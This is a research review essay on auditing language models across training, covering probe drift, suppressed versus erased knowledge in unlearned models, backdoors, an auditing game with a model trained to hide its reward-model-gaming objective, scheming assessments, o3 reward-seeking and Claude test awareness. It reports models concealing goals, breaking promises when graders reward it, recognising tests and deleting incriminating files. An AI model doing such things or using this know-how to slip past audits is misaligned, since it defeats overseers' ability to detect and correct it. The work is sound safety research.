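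The quick check should include labelled positive examples as well as benign ones. Shire and Kim built updates to lower a probe's scores on one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they targeted, both the AUC check and the benign-prompt check missed the damage in three of five attempts. Testing on a few dozen labelled prompts per category, kept out of training, revealed it every time. An ordinary update could unintentionally cause the same kind of narrow gap.

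When there are too many probes to test at once, Duan suggests using a statistical model to rank them by expected loss. The model used only facts known before the update, such as the layer, the monitored property and the spread of the old activations. It did clearly better than past averages for kinds of update that were not in its training data, but only slightly better when the model being probed was new. Duan recommends using the ranking to decide which probes to test first, but still testing all of them.

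## Whether a representation that can no longer be read is gone

If a newly trained linear probe also fails, the information may be gone or may be encoded nonlinearly. Similarly, when a behaviour disappears, the model may have lost what the behaviour depended on, or may still have it but no longer use it. The difference matters for safety because a little further training can restore a behaviour that was only suppressed.

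Five tests help to separate these cases.

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh linear probe | The property is still linearly readable and the old probe was out of date | The property is nonlinear, sits at another layer or position, or is gone |
| Realignment to an old checkpoint | The activations moved, and a linear map can undo the movement | The change was more complicated, or the text used to fit the map didn't involve the property |
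| Nonlinear probe | The information is there in a more complicated form, or the probe worked it out for itself | The information is gone, or the probe had too few examples |
| Causal intervention | The model still has the information, and something was blocking its use | The information is gone, or the auditor changed the wrong part of the model |
| Brief retraining | Something that supports the behaviour survived | The information is gone, or training suppressed it very strongly |

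### Where the tests can mislead

A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can compute a property itself instead of finding it in the model. For example, the activations for "17 + 25 = 43" contain the three numbers, so a powerful enough probe trained to detect wrong sums could learn to add and flag the error even if the model never checked it. Testing the probe on random labels shows whether it can memorise its examples, but not whether it has learned to add. A better control is to fit the same probe on a checkpoint from before the model learned arithmetic. If the probe does as well there, it is doing the addition itself.

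Causal interventions give stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When a statement of harmful intent accompanied each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The team traced the errors to a refusal feature that drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Steering against the feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Steering against a single feature can't supply the right answers to dozens of different questions, so the model must have had that knowledge already. An auditor who copies whole activations from an old checkpoint into a new one can't make this argument, because the copied activations may contain the answer.

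A failed intervention is much weaker evidence. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is misbehaviour that a hidden trigger sets off. Steering along a probe direction worked no better than steering along random directions, although every model had a backdoor. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an auditor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

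An intervention can also be too small. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that it took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts. Switching off ten neurons and seeing no effect would therefore show very little.

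Retraining a model to test whether it still holds some knowledge can also teach it that knowledge. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem in a 2024 study of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that nobody could infer from the first set. 新智元 reports that accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

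Retraining also seems to show correctly when knowledge is missing. GRAM, a pretraining method, routes dangerous knowledge into small modules that developers can delete later. AE Studio, which worked on the method, reports that fine-tuning failed to restore the deleted knowledge. The same attack on a model treated with a leading unlearning method restored the knowledge almost to its original level. Anthropic cautions that the evaluations measured only next-token prediction and that the team has not tried GRAM at frontier scale.

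### Fast suppression and slow loss in an artificial grammar

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a representation outlasts the behaviour it supports. They used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly what the model should represent.

In the main version of the grammar, each symbol has six rules, each of which expands it into a different pair of lower-level symbols. The six pairs are synonyms, like different phrasings of one idea. Four rounds of expansion turn a single symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens, and the model sees only the tokens. A transformer with 12.6 million parameters first learned the full grammar by predicting the next token. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol, leaving out the other three (the deleted rules).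 The fine-tuning introduced no new rules and did not explicitly penalize the model for using the deleted ones.

At the start of fine-tuning, half of the expansions in the model's own sequences used deleted rules. This share soon fell to almost zero at all four levels of the grammar. To track the representation, the group replaced a kept rule in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the model's activations on the two inputs. A model that still treats the rules as synonyms should have nearly the same activations on both. The similarity stayed close to 1 after the model had stopped generating deleted rules, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

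In between, the model could still read the deleted rules. When they appeared earlier in a sequence, it predicted the next token almost as well as is mathematically possible. But it hardly ever generated deleted rules when continuing such a sequence, so an auditor who looked only at generated text would have concluded that the rules were gone.

The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update:

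- steps until the behaviour disappears ∝ 1/η
- steps until the representation deteriorates ∝ 1/η²

According to the group, a consistent training signal suppresses the behaviour, while random noise in the updates wears away the representation. Suppose a weight has to move 100 times the size of one update. If every update points the same way, it arrives in 100 steps. If the updates point in random directions, its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so it takes about 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore delays the suppression tenfold and the loss of the representation a hundredfold.

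Higher levels of the grammar took longer to suppress. The time grew in proportion to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. But the representations at the three levels the group tracked all began to deteriorate at about the same time.

Two further experiments support the noise explanation. In one, the group changed the loss so that training stopped pushing down tokens that were already very improbable. The suppression levelled off, but the representation decayed on the same schedule. In the other, they pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values during fine-tuning. With a strong enough pull, the model still stopped using the deleted rules but kept their representation for the whole run. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead, which could make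 the representation disappear faster. It acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps.

Luo and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint using only the kept rules, then tested it on the deleted ones. Its accuracy would fall if the model lost the deleted rules, but also if it began to represent them differently from the kept ones, so the probe alone can't distinguish between the two.

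The group retrained checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning on the full grammar. Checkpoints from between the two timescales relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. The latest checkpoint kept this advantage only at the top level, so most of what had supported the rules was probably gone. This test used a single seed.

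The experiment also shows why slow relearning doesn't prove that a representation was erased. Relearning began to take longer while the linear probe's accuracy was still almost perfect, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to undo that first. The bottom-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even when their representation was intact, because a new network learns them in very few steps. Retraining is therefore more informative about behaviours that are hard to learn.

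### The same pattern with English and French

In a more realistic experiment, Luo and colleagues pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on text that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To track its representation of French, they compared its activations for French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of activations became more alike only after step 100, a sign that the model was losing the ability to make sense of French. An experiment with English and Turkish, which differ much more in structure, gave similar results.

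When the group retrained on both languages, the checkpoint from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English. That English-only model is the right baseline. It learned French faster than a random network did, so a comparison with a random network would have made it look as though some French had survived.

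French was suppressed but intact for only a short time. A hundred steps were about 3 million tokens, or 0.1% of pretraining. The grammar model kept its representation for far longer, so the results are better evidence for the order of events than for any particular number of steps.

### When freshly fitted probes fail too

Dingeto reports the clearest case of apparent erasure, which came from an attempt to make a small model easier to explain. The model read stories built from a template, so Dingeto knew which name, place and object each activation could contain. Dingeto used a natural-language autoencoder to describe and rebuild these activations, then trained the story model to move its activations closer to the reconstructions.

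A reconstruction leaves out whatever the description missed, so this training removed those details from the activations. Freshly fitted probes lost accuracy at every training strength tested, which rules out a simple rotation of the activations as the cause. The model's predictions of the text didn't get worse, so a developer watching the ordinary loss would have had no warning.

Dingeto concludes that the information itself was gone. That is likely for the activations tested, given how the training worked, but newly trained linear probes can't rule out that the information remained in a nonlinear form. The probes also read only one layer at one position. A transformer can attend to the position where a name first appeared, so a name missing from one activation may still be available to the model.

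In a second experiment in the same paper, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with small added classifiers that kept 64 common words linearly readable from its activations, then fine-tuned it without the classifiers. The AUC of newly trained probes for whether those words had appeared recently fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000. For an ordinary model, it stayed at about 0.78 throughout. Changing the first model's activations there had almost no effect on its behavior, so perhaps the readability faded quickly because nothing else in the model relied on it.

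### Hidden knowledge in unlearned models

Unlearning is meant to erase knowledge, which makes it a practical test of the difference between suppression and erasure. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

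The usual check for whether unlearning has removed knowledge is a multiple-choice exam. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, which is what guessing gives with four options. The researchers also removed the letters A to D and compared the probability that each model gave to the text of each answer. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. This may overstate how much knowledge remains, since some of those answers could be easy to guess from the wording. Testing a model that had never learned about hacking would show how many could be guessed this way.

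The interventions provide better evidence. Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the models' activations in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. These models ranked the correct answer first only 32% to 47% of the time, so the probability test alone would have suggested that much of the knowledge was gone. Removing the shift raised the figure to between 72% and 84%. As with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one direction can't supply the answers to many different questions, which suggests that the models still had the knowledge.

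In several other models, restoring a few dozen of each model's about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. The restored neurons could themselves hold some of the knowledge, but a few dozen are unlikely to store many separate facts, given how many neurons it usually took to remove one fact.

The study found two main ways in which training had hidden the knowledge. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam left a kind of backdoor, in which cybersecurity text disrupts the model's computation. Others, including gradient ascent and a method called TAR, let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output by making neurons that are active on all text many times stronger. Neither mechanism requires the model to be hiding anything on purpose.

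Knowledge can also be partly hidden and partly lost. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) examined an unlearning method that fills the activations with junk on hazardous topics. Removing the junk recovered much, but not all, of the knowledge.

### How soon to test, and what to compare with

An audit soon after a behaviour disappears may find a representation that a much later audit cannot. In the English–French experiment, an auditor would have found French nearly intact at step 100 but little of it at step 1,000. With checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, the auditor would have seen a bilingual model and then one that had largely lost French, with no sign that French had been suppressed before it was lost.

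How much this matters depends on what an auditor wants to know. To learn whether a finished model can still help with hacking, the auditor should test the finished model. The knowledge may have decayed by then, which is a good outcome. But learning what a model represented when it stopped misbehaving requires a checkpoint from soon afterwards, so developers should save one as soon as they notice that a behaviour has gone, even if they have no time to examine it yet.

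If the noise explanation is right, the number of elapsed steps is a poor measure of how much a representation has decayed. Noise would accumulate with the sum of the squared learning rates, so 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.0001 would add as much noise as 100,000 steps at 0.00001. This is an extrapolation, because Luo and colleagues held the learning rate constant in fine-tuning.

An auditor can compare the new checkpoint with one from before the behaviour disappeared. If the same kind of probe, fitted with the same examples, works on the old checkpoint and fails on the new one, training changed something. The old checkpoint also provides the paired activations for realignment. The anti-unlearning interventions needed it too, because returning neurons to an earlier state requires a record of that state. For retraining, the baseline should be a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour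 or, if none is available, a similar model that never learned it.

The order of events probably carries over to large models better than the timing does. The unlearning results show that, in models far larger than the grammar model, unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, but they don't show how long the hidden knowledge would survive further training. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single formatting style, and found a similar gap between behaviour and representation only in limited cases.

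Representations of safety-relevant properties may last longer than the deleted rules did. Those rules vanished from the training data, so nothing counteracted the noise. Text about lying and cheating keeps appearing in ordinary training data, and a model needs some representation of both to predict it. That would preserve the concept of deception, but not necessarily the model's representation of its own deception, which is what an auditor cares about.

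Training that teaches something new may also have different effects. When the group replaced some of the grammar's rules instead of deleting them, the model's predictions got worse at first and it had to relearn several levels. All of these experiments used supervised training, so an auditor can't use them to predict how long a model's representation of its grader will remain readable after the model stops writing about the grader during reinforcement learning.

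## What earlier checkpoints can show that the finished model may not

An earlier checkpoint may still contain a representation that later training gradually removes, but that alone is no reason to audit it. People will use the finished model, so its faults are the ones that can do harm. If an earlier checkpoint often used slurs and the released model never does, the earlier fault doesn't matter. An audit at the end also covers every change that training made, whereas an audit that finds no faults midway through training can be out of date within days.

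This argument works only if testers can verify that the fault is gone. They can check for slurs by prompting the model many times, but it's harder to check for a tendency to behave well only during tests, or for a backdoor, whose trigger they would have to guess. An auditor might learn more about faults like these from an earlier checkpoint or the training data than from the finished model.

If the developer has saved earlier checkpoints, an auditor can wait until training ends and then compare them with the finished model. By then, though, it is too late to stop or change the run.

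### A hidden objective in a finished model

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of what auditors can find without earlier checkpoints. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know it tried to discover it.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which stand in for human judges during preference training. The trainers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about all 52 with documents describing them, then trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it was pursuing high scores in general and hadn't just learned 47 separate behaviours. Haiku readily admitted this objective when asked, so the trainers also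 taught it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour.

The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the very small part of the training data that described the biases, then either reading the full list there or asking the model for it. The team with no access to the training data failed.

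On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE features that became active, and found one for reward-model biases. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to the prompt worked just as well, without examining the model's internals.

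The SAE was more useful when the auditor started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. The text search returned only other recipes when given this one. But the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases, and switching those on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

The game is evidence for auditing the finished model, since three of the four teams diagnosed one that had been trained to hide its objective. It is stronger evidence for giving auditors access to the training data. But Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and a real fault may not trace back to one small set of documents. The teams' access to the model also varied, so the missing training data may not be the only reason the fourth team failed.

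Without the concealment training, an auditor could have asked the model about its objective. If a real model acquired an objective first and learned to hide it later, the checkpoints in between would be the easiest to audit. The game didn't cover this case. The trainers taught the objective and the concealment in parallel, and no team reported using an earlier checkpoint.

### Apollo Research's proposal

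Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming. Apollo, which evaluates models for this kind of behaviour, intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. It proposes three kinds:

- checkpoint evaluations, in which testers prompt intermediate checkpoints and read their written reasoning;
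- data inspections, in which they examine the fine-tuning data, the reinforcement learning tasks and graders, and the model's attempts at those tasks;
- process reviews, in which they examine the developer's record of what it noticed during the run and what it changed in response.

Apollo considers data inspections necessary because a checkpoint that schemes in a test may never have schemed in training. If it did scheme on its training tasks and scored well, training was rewarding scheming, which is much more worrying.

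Earlier checkpoints can also narrow the search through the training data. Apollo suggests choosing two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the data used between them. If a behaviour changed just once, a tester can halve the range of checkpoints with each test, so six tests would locate the change among 64 intervals.

Apollo Research defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while deliberately hiding intentions or abilities from the developers. The proposal covers only models whose goals stay fairly stable from one conversation to the next. Such a model escapes detection only if it judges well when it is safe to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other circumstances.

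The case for examining the training run assumes that scheming would be visible at some point during post-training and much harder to see in the finished model. The author isn't certain of either premise but puts the chance that both are true at more than about 50%. If the premises were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71% for the chance of both to reach 50%. But Apollo argues that the assessments would be worth establishing even if it were only plausible that both are true.

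The same reasoning applies to some faults that a developer introduces on purpose. A company could train a model to secretly favour one client, or to do badly at certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. To find this in the finished model, an auditor would have to guess the trigger or detect a faint statistical bias, but the training data would probably contain direct evidence. Earlier checkpoints might also be safer to test, if a model becomes misaligned before it becomes capable enough to do damage during an evaluation.

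### Three ways scheming could arise

The author assumes that dangerous scheming has to develop during training. A model could think of deceiving its developers for the first time while in use, but it would probably lack a stable goal and an accurate idea of what its overseers notice.

The author finds reinforcement learning on long tasks the most plausible way for a model to start playing along with training to protect a goal its developers don't want. In this scenario, the model learns to plan towards goals, including the unwanted one. Openly pursuing that goal would lower its score on some tasks, so it tries playing along, and training rewards it for doing so. Playing along is hard at first, so the model would have to work some of it out in its written reasoning, where people could read it. This assumes that the developer hasn't trained the reasoning to please a grader, moved it out of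 text, or repeatedly trained new models on the outputs of old ones whose reasoning was already unreadable.

Training could also bring out a misaligned persona from the many characters the model learned in pretraining, without any written plan. The author still expects visible signs, because a model with a broadly bad persona would misbehave in obvious ways until it learned what its overseers catch. Research on emergent misalignment gives this some support, because narrow training led models to misbehave on unrelated subjects, though those models had no apparent reason to hide their misbehaviour.

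The author thinks scheming is unlikely to come from pretraining. Predicting text gives a model little incentive to pursue goals, and with no written reasoning, any scheming would have to happen entirely in its activations. If it did, the author sees no reason to expect anyone to detect it during training without significant progress in interpretability. So the claim that scheming would be visible applies only to scheming that begins in post-training.

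### Why it might be harder to see at the end

Training penalises the misbehaviour that graders detect. A model with generally bad tendencies would lose most of them and might keep only those that graders rarely see. A model that misbehaves when oversight seems weak would sometimes misjudge the oversight, get a low score and become more careful. To see it misbehave at the end of training, testers would have to convince a capable and cautious model that nobody is watching.

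The author is less confident that written reasoning becomes less revealing, but gives three reasons why it might. With practice, a model may no longer need to write out some steps, and length penalties encourage it to omit them. Training for a helpful and harmless tone can also affect the reasoning, so that the model describes a bad plan in milder words. And a developer that finds alarming reasoning has an incentive to keep adding nicer examples until that reasoning disappears.

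As possible evidence for the effect of practice, the author notes that on one of Apollo's test suites, GPT-5.6 was less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention being tested. Recognising a test may have become so easy that the model didn't need to reason about it. However, this compares two released models instead of two checkpoints from one run, and GPT-5.6 may just have thought about testing less. By contrast, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than Anthropic's earlier models to mention being evaluated.

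### Reward-seeking during an o3 training run

Nobody has yet caught a scheming model in ordinary training, so the available evidence is about related tendencies, such as reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker may want a high score for its own sake or to protect another goal, and only the second motive resembles scheming.

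Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI measured reward-seeking at four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers needed an unusual method because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that seeks to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

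They therefore gave two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

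In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The group ran this test on an early and a late checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
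| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p, for their other results because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. For the late checkpoint, the difference in log-odds is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91), or about 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

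When the copies believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one. An auditor who tested only under that condition would have concluded that the model had become more honest, when its honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This supports the view that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as training goes on. But an ordinary test would have found the problem, because the late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before the fine-tuning. The absolute rates also need careful interpretation, because the fine-tuning lowered the early checkpoint's rate under both beliefs, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

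The group also used three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws, and paired those three with each other as controls. Covering both versions of each belief took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, or 144 in all. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while the pairs without the grader changed little. If later checkpoints had only absorbed the documents better, those pairs should have shifted too. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

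The group validated the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, though the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. It also found much more reward-seeking in a version that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on coding tests, where the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a developer could treat a sudden rise in the measure as a warning of reward hacking, but they haven't tested this within a training run.

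Comparing checkpoints makes the method more reliable. If the documents about the grader are more persuasive than those about OpenAI's leadership, a model tested on its own will look more reward-seeking than it is. The same bias affects every checkpoint, so it can't easily explain a rise in apparent reward-seeking between them. A null result would still be ambiguous, because the group had to adjust the fine-tuning many times before it worked reliably.

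Reward-seeking was easiest to see late in this run, and the written reasoning did not become less revealing. In separate tests, two o3 checkpoints discussed their grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues report that earlier work found an increase over the same run in "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model also came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on.

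These results count against gradual concealment, at least in training aimed at capabilities. But the released o3 also went through safety training, and the study didn't measure reward-seeking after that. If safety training made the model behave honestly whenever it expected honesty to be graded, without reducing its reward-seeking, the released model would look better than it was, and the last checkpoint before safety training would reveal more. That checkpoint is therefore particularly useful to save.

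### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A study in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compared a finished model's activations with those of an earlier checkpoint. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about equally well on others, which reduces the risk that drift spoiled the comparison. They then ran the same sets of prompts through an early post-training checkpoint and the final model, and ranked the SAE's features by how much their average activation increased.

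Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One that the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased the most on two of the four sets. On one of those, artificial scenarios called honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so this one can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. The features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining text.

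Someone had to judge which features in the ranking mattered, because the top ten also included features for colons after field names and for fragments of words. The honeypots were also very similar to scenarios the developers had used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of scenario rather than testing in general.

Test awareness made the final model's good behaviour harder to interpret. The model took no misaligned action on any of 100 honeypot prompts, but in more than 80 of them it said that it might be in a test. To check whether this explained the good behaviour, Anthropic suppressed directions in the model's activations related to fakery, fiction and testing. Suppressing some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions, to as much as 8% or 9%, but for many the rate stayed at zero. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions. In one scenario,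 the model normally refused to delete files that incriminated it and said nothing about a test. It deleted them when a testing direction was suppressed, so it may normally have recognised the test without saying so.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on an earlier checkpoint, where misaligned actions rose more than in the final model. They concluded that test awareness accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model had also genuinely improved. Features linked to a harmful AI persona had become less active, which fits this conclusion.

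Another possible explanation is that the final model behaved better partly because it still recognised more of the tests. Suppressing almost any of the directions eliminated the earlier checkpoint's remarks about being tested, but only made the final model's remarks less frequent. The directions could also mix test awareness with something closer to ethics, although the researchers consider this unlikely. Comparing the two models at equal levels of remaining test awareness would give a clearer answer. Even so, an auditor with only the final model couldn't have compared them.

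The earlier checkpoint also allowed an analysis that the final model couldn't support. The researchers wanted to know whether, among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which ones would be misaligned. The final model mentioned tests so often that too few other replies remained for reliable statistics. The researchers therefore used 1,000 replies from the earlier checkpoint and found that the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance.

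They also used earlier models to exaggerate what training had changed. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The researchers sampled text from the scores

amplified = final + α · (final − earlier)

Suppose a token that begins a remark about testing scores 1 in the earlier model and 2 in the final one. With α = 1, its amplified score is 3. Amplification made remarks about testing more frequent and often moved them earlier in the reply. An auditor can use the method to look for rare new behaviour without deciding in advance what it is. The method works with a previous release as well as an earlier checkpoint, and the published examples used Claude Sonnet 4. But two releases differ in more ways than two checkpoints of one model, so the cause of any difference is harder to identify.

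Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested more often as training went on. Its written reasoning therefore became more informative on this subject, as o3's had about graders, but its behaviour in tests became less so because it increasingly recognised them as tests. One kind of evidence can therefore improve while the other weakens, although Apollo's author expects both to weaken together.

### What reading activations adds

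Apollo's proposal relies mainly on behaviour, written reasoning and training data. It concedes that the whole concern would disappear if interpretability could reliably detect schemers, because auditors could then examine only the finished model.

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes understanding a trained model by examining it (inspection transparency) from understanding when and why its features developed (training process transparency). He gives the discovery of the phase change that produces induction heads as an example of training process transparency.

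Hubinger also separates best-case questions, such as what one attention head does, from worst-case questions, such as whether a certain structure exists anywhere in the model. Ruling out deception requires answering a worst-case question, which is harder when the model is trying to hide. Even a model that knows little about the auditors' tools could avoid them by rarely thinking about deception. Hubinger suspects that understanding such a model's training may be the only way to answer worst-case questions about it, because auditors who followed its development might see it planning to evade them.

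If Hubinger is right, better tools would depend on earlier checkpoints, whereas Apollo's author expects better tools to make them unnecessary. But Hubinger's view is a guess about methods nobody has built yet. It explains how understanding training could help auditors catch a deceptive model, but it doesn't show that a thorough enough examination of the finished model would miss the deception.

For now, activations can show an auditor what a model notices but doesn't write down. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders to measure awareness of graders during training on coding tasks. The researchers turned the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript into descriptions and had Claude judge whether the descriptions referred to a grader that the text didn't mention. They separated cases where the model merely assumed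 it would be graded from those where it seemed to be working out how to satisfy the grader.

Both kinds became more common over training in tasks that the researchers had already classified as vulnerable to grader exploitation, but the mere assumption increased more. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also flagged more transcripts over time, but far fewer than the autoencoders did. An auditor relying on the text could therefore have seen the trend, but would have greatly underestimated how common grader awareness was.

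The gap may be smaller than it looks. The autoencoders sometimes produce false details, and they were applied to 50 tokens per transcript, any of which could yield one. The text monitor also checked for something slightly different, references to instructions that weren't in the task. Other checks suggest that the autoencoders' mentions of graders weren't just errors. The autoencoders found much less grader awareness in the less vulnerable tasks and little in transcripts from use inside the company, and separate probes gave higher scores to the transcripts they had flagged. An SAE failed to measure grader awareness at all, perhaps because it had no suitable feature.

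Suppressing grader awareness changed the model's style more than its substance. The model displayed its virtue less often, flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls and announced less often that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. They ran these experiments on a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released one in important ways, so the released model may have developed differently.

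An auditor who ran the finished model only on realistic prompts would probably miss most of this, because grader awareness was low outside training. But giving the finished model some of its old training tasks might be enough to find it without an earlier checkpoint. The earlier checkpoints show that the awareness grew during training, which helps an auditor work out what caused it.

Reading activations would matter most for scheming that begins in pretraining, because all of it would take place in the activations. None of these studies tested for such scheming, and none found a dangerous tendency that was visible in an earlier checkpoint but hidden in the finished model, which is what the proposal is meant to catch. Anthropic's auditing game could be adapted to test whether earlier checkpoints help auditors find such a tendency. The trainers would teach a model an objective, then teach it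 to hide that objective, and save checkpoints throughout. Only some of the teams would get the earlier checkpoints, and none would get the training data, so the results would show how much the checkpoints help on their own.

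## How acting on audit results can weaken later audits

When a developer changes a training run to fix a problem that an audit found, the next audit can become less informative. Suppose a probe flags a checkpoint for deception, and the developer adjusts the training until the probe no longer flags the model. The adjustments may have removed the deception or only the pattern that the probe detects, and the model passes in both cases.

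### Four uses of an audit result

The risk of hiding a problem instead of fixing it grows with selection pressure, which is how strongly the audit's result influences the deployed model's weights.

| Use of the result | Influence on the model | Selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Recording it | None, as long as nobody acts on the record | None |
| Discarding flagged runs | Decides which models survive but alters none of them | Low |
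| Changing the data and resuming | Alters later training through people's choice of what to fix | Higher, and it grows with each round |
| Putting the detector's score into the training objective | Alters the weights at every step | Highest |

One bit of selection halves a set of candidates. If 87.5% of runs pass an audit, keeping only those applies about 0.2 bits of selection (log₂(1/0.875)). Including a detector in the training objective exerts far more pressure. In the probe experiments described below, each training step used the probe's scores on up to 4,096 tokens, and the training algorithm calculated how to change the weights to lower those scores. The harmfulness runs took 50 such steps.

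Changing the training data can create pressure toward behavior that audits miss, and this pressure is easy to overlook. Suppose a model can cheat the graders of ten programming tasks, and a monitor notices the cheating on eight. If the developer repairs only those eight, the model can still earn reward for cheating, but only in ways that the monitor misses. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quotes OpenAI researchers who had this concern about a monitor that reads written reasoning. They thought the pressure might be very slight, and they had found no evidence of the effect.

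### What a pass is worth after discarding or patching

An example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 10% of 1,000 training runs produce a misaligned model, and an audit catches 80% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Misaligned | Aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |

If the developer discards the flagged runs, 20 / 875, or about 2.3%, of the passing models are misaligned.

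Now suppose the developer patches every flagged run until it passes. The patches fix 40 of the 80 flagged models that were misaligned and only hide the problem in the other 40. The 45 false alarms were never misaligned. All 1,000 models now pass, but 60 of them, or 6%, are misaligned, counting the 20 that the audit missed and the 40 whose problem was hidden.

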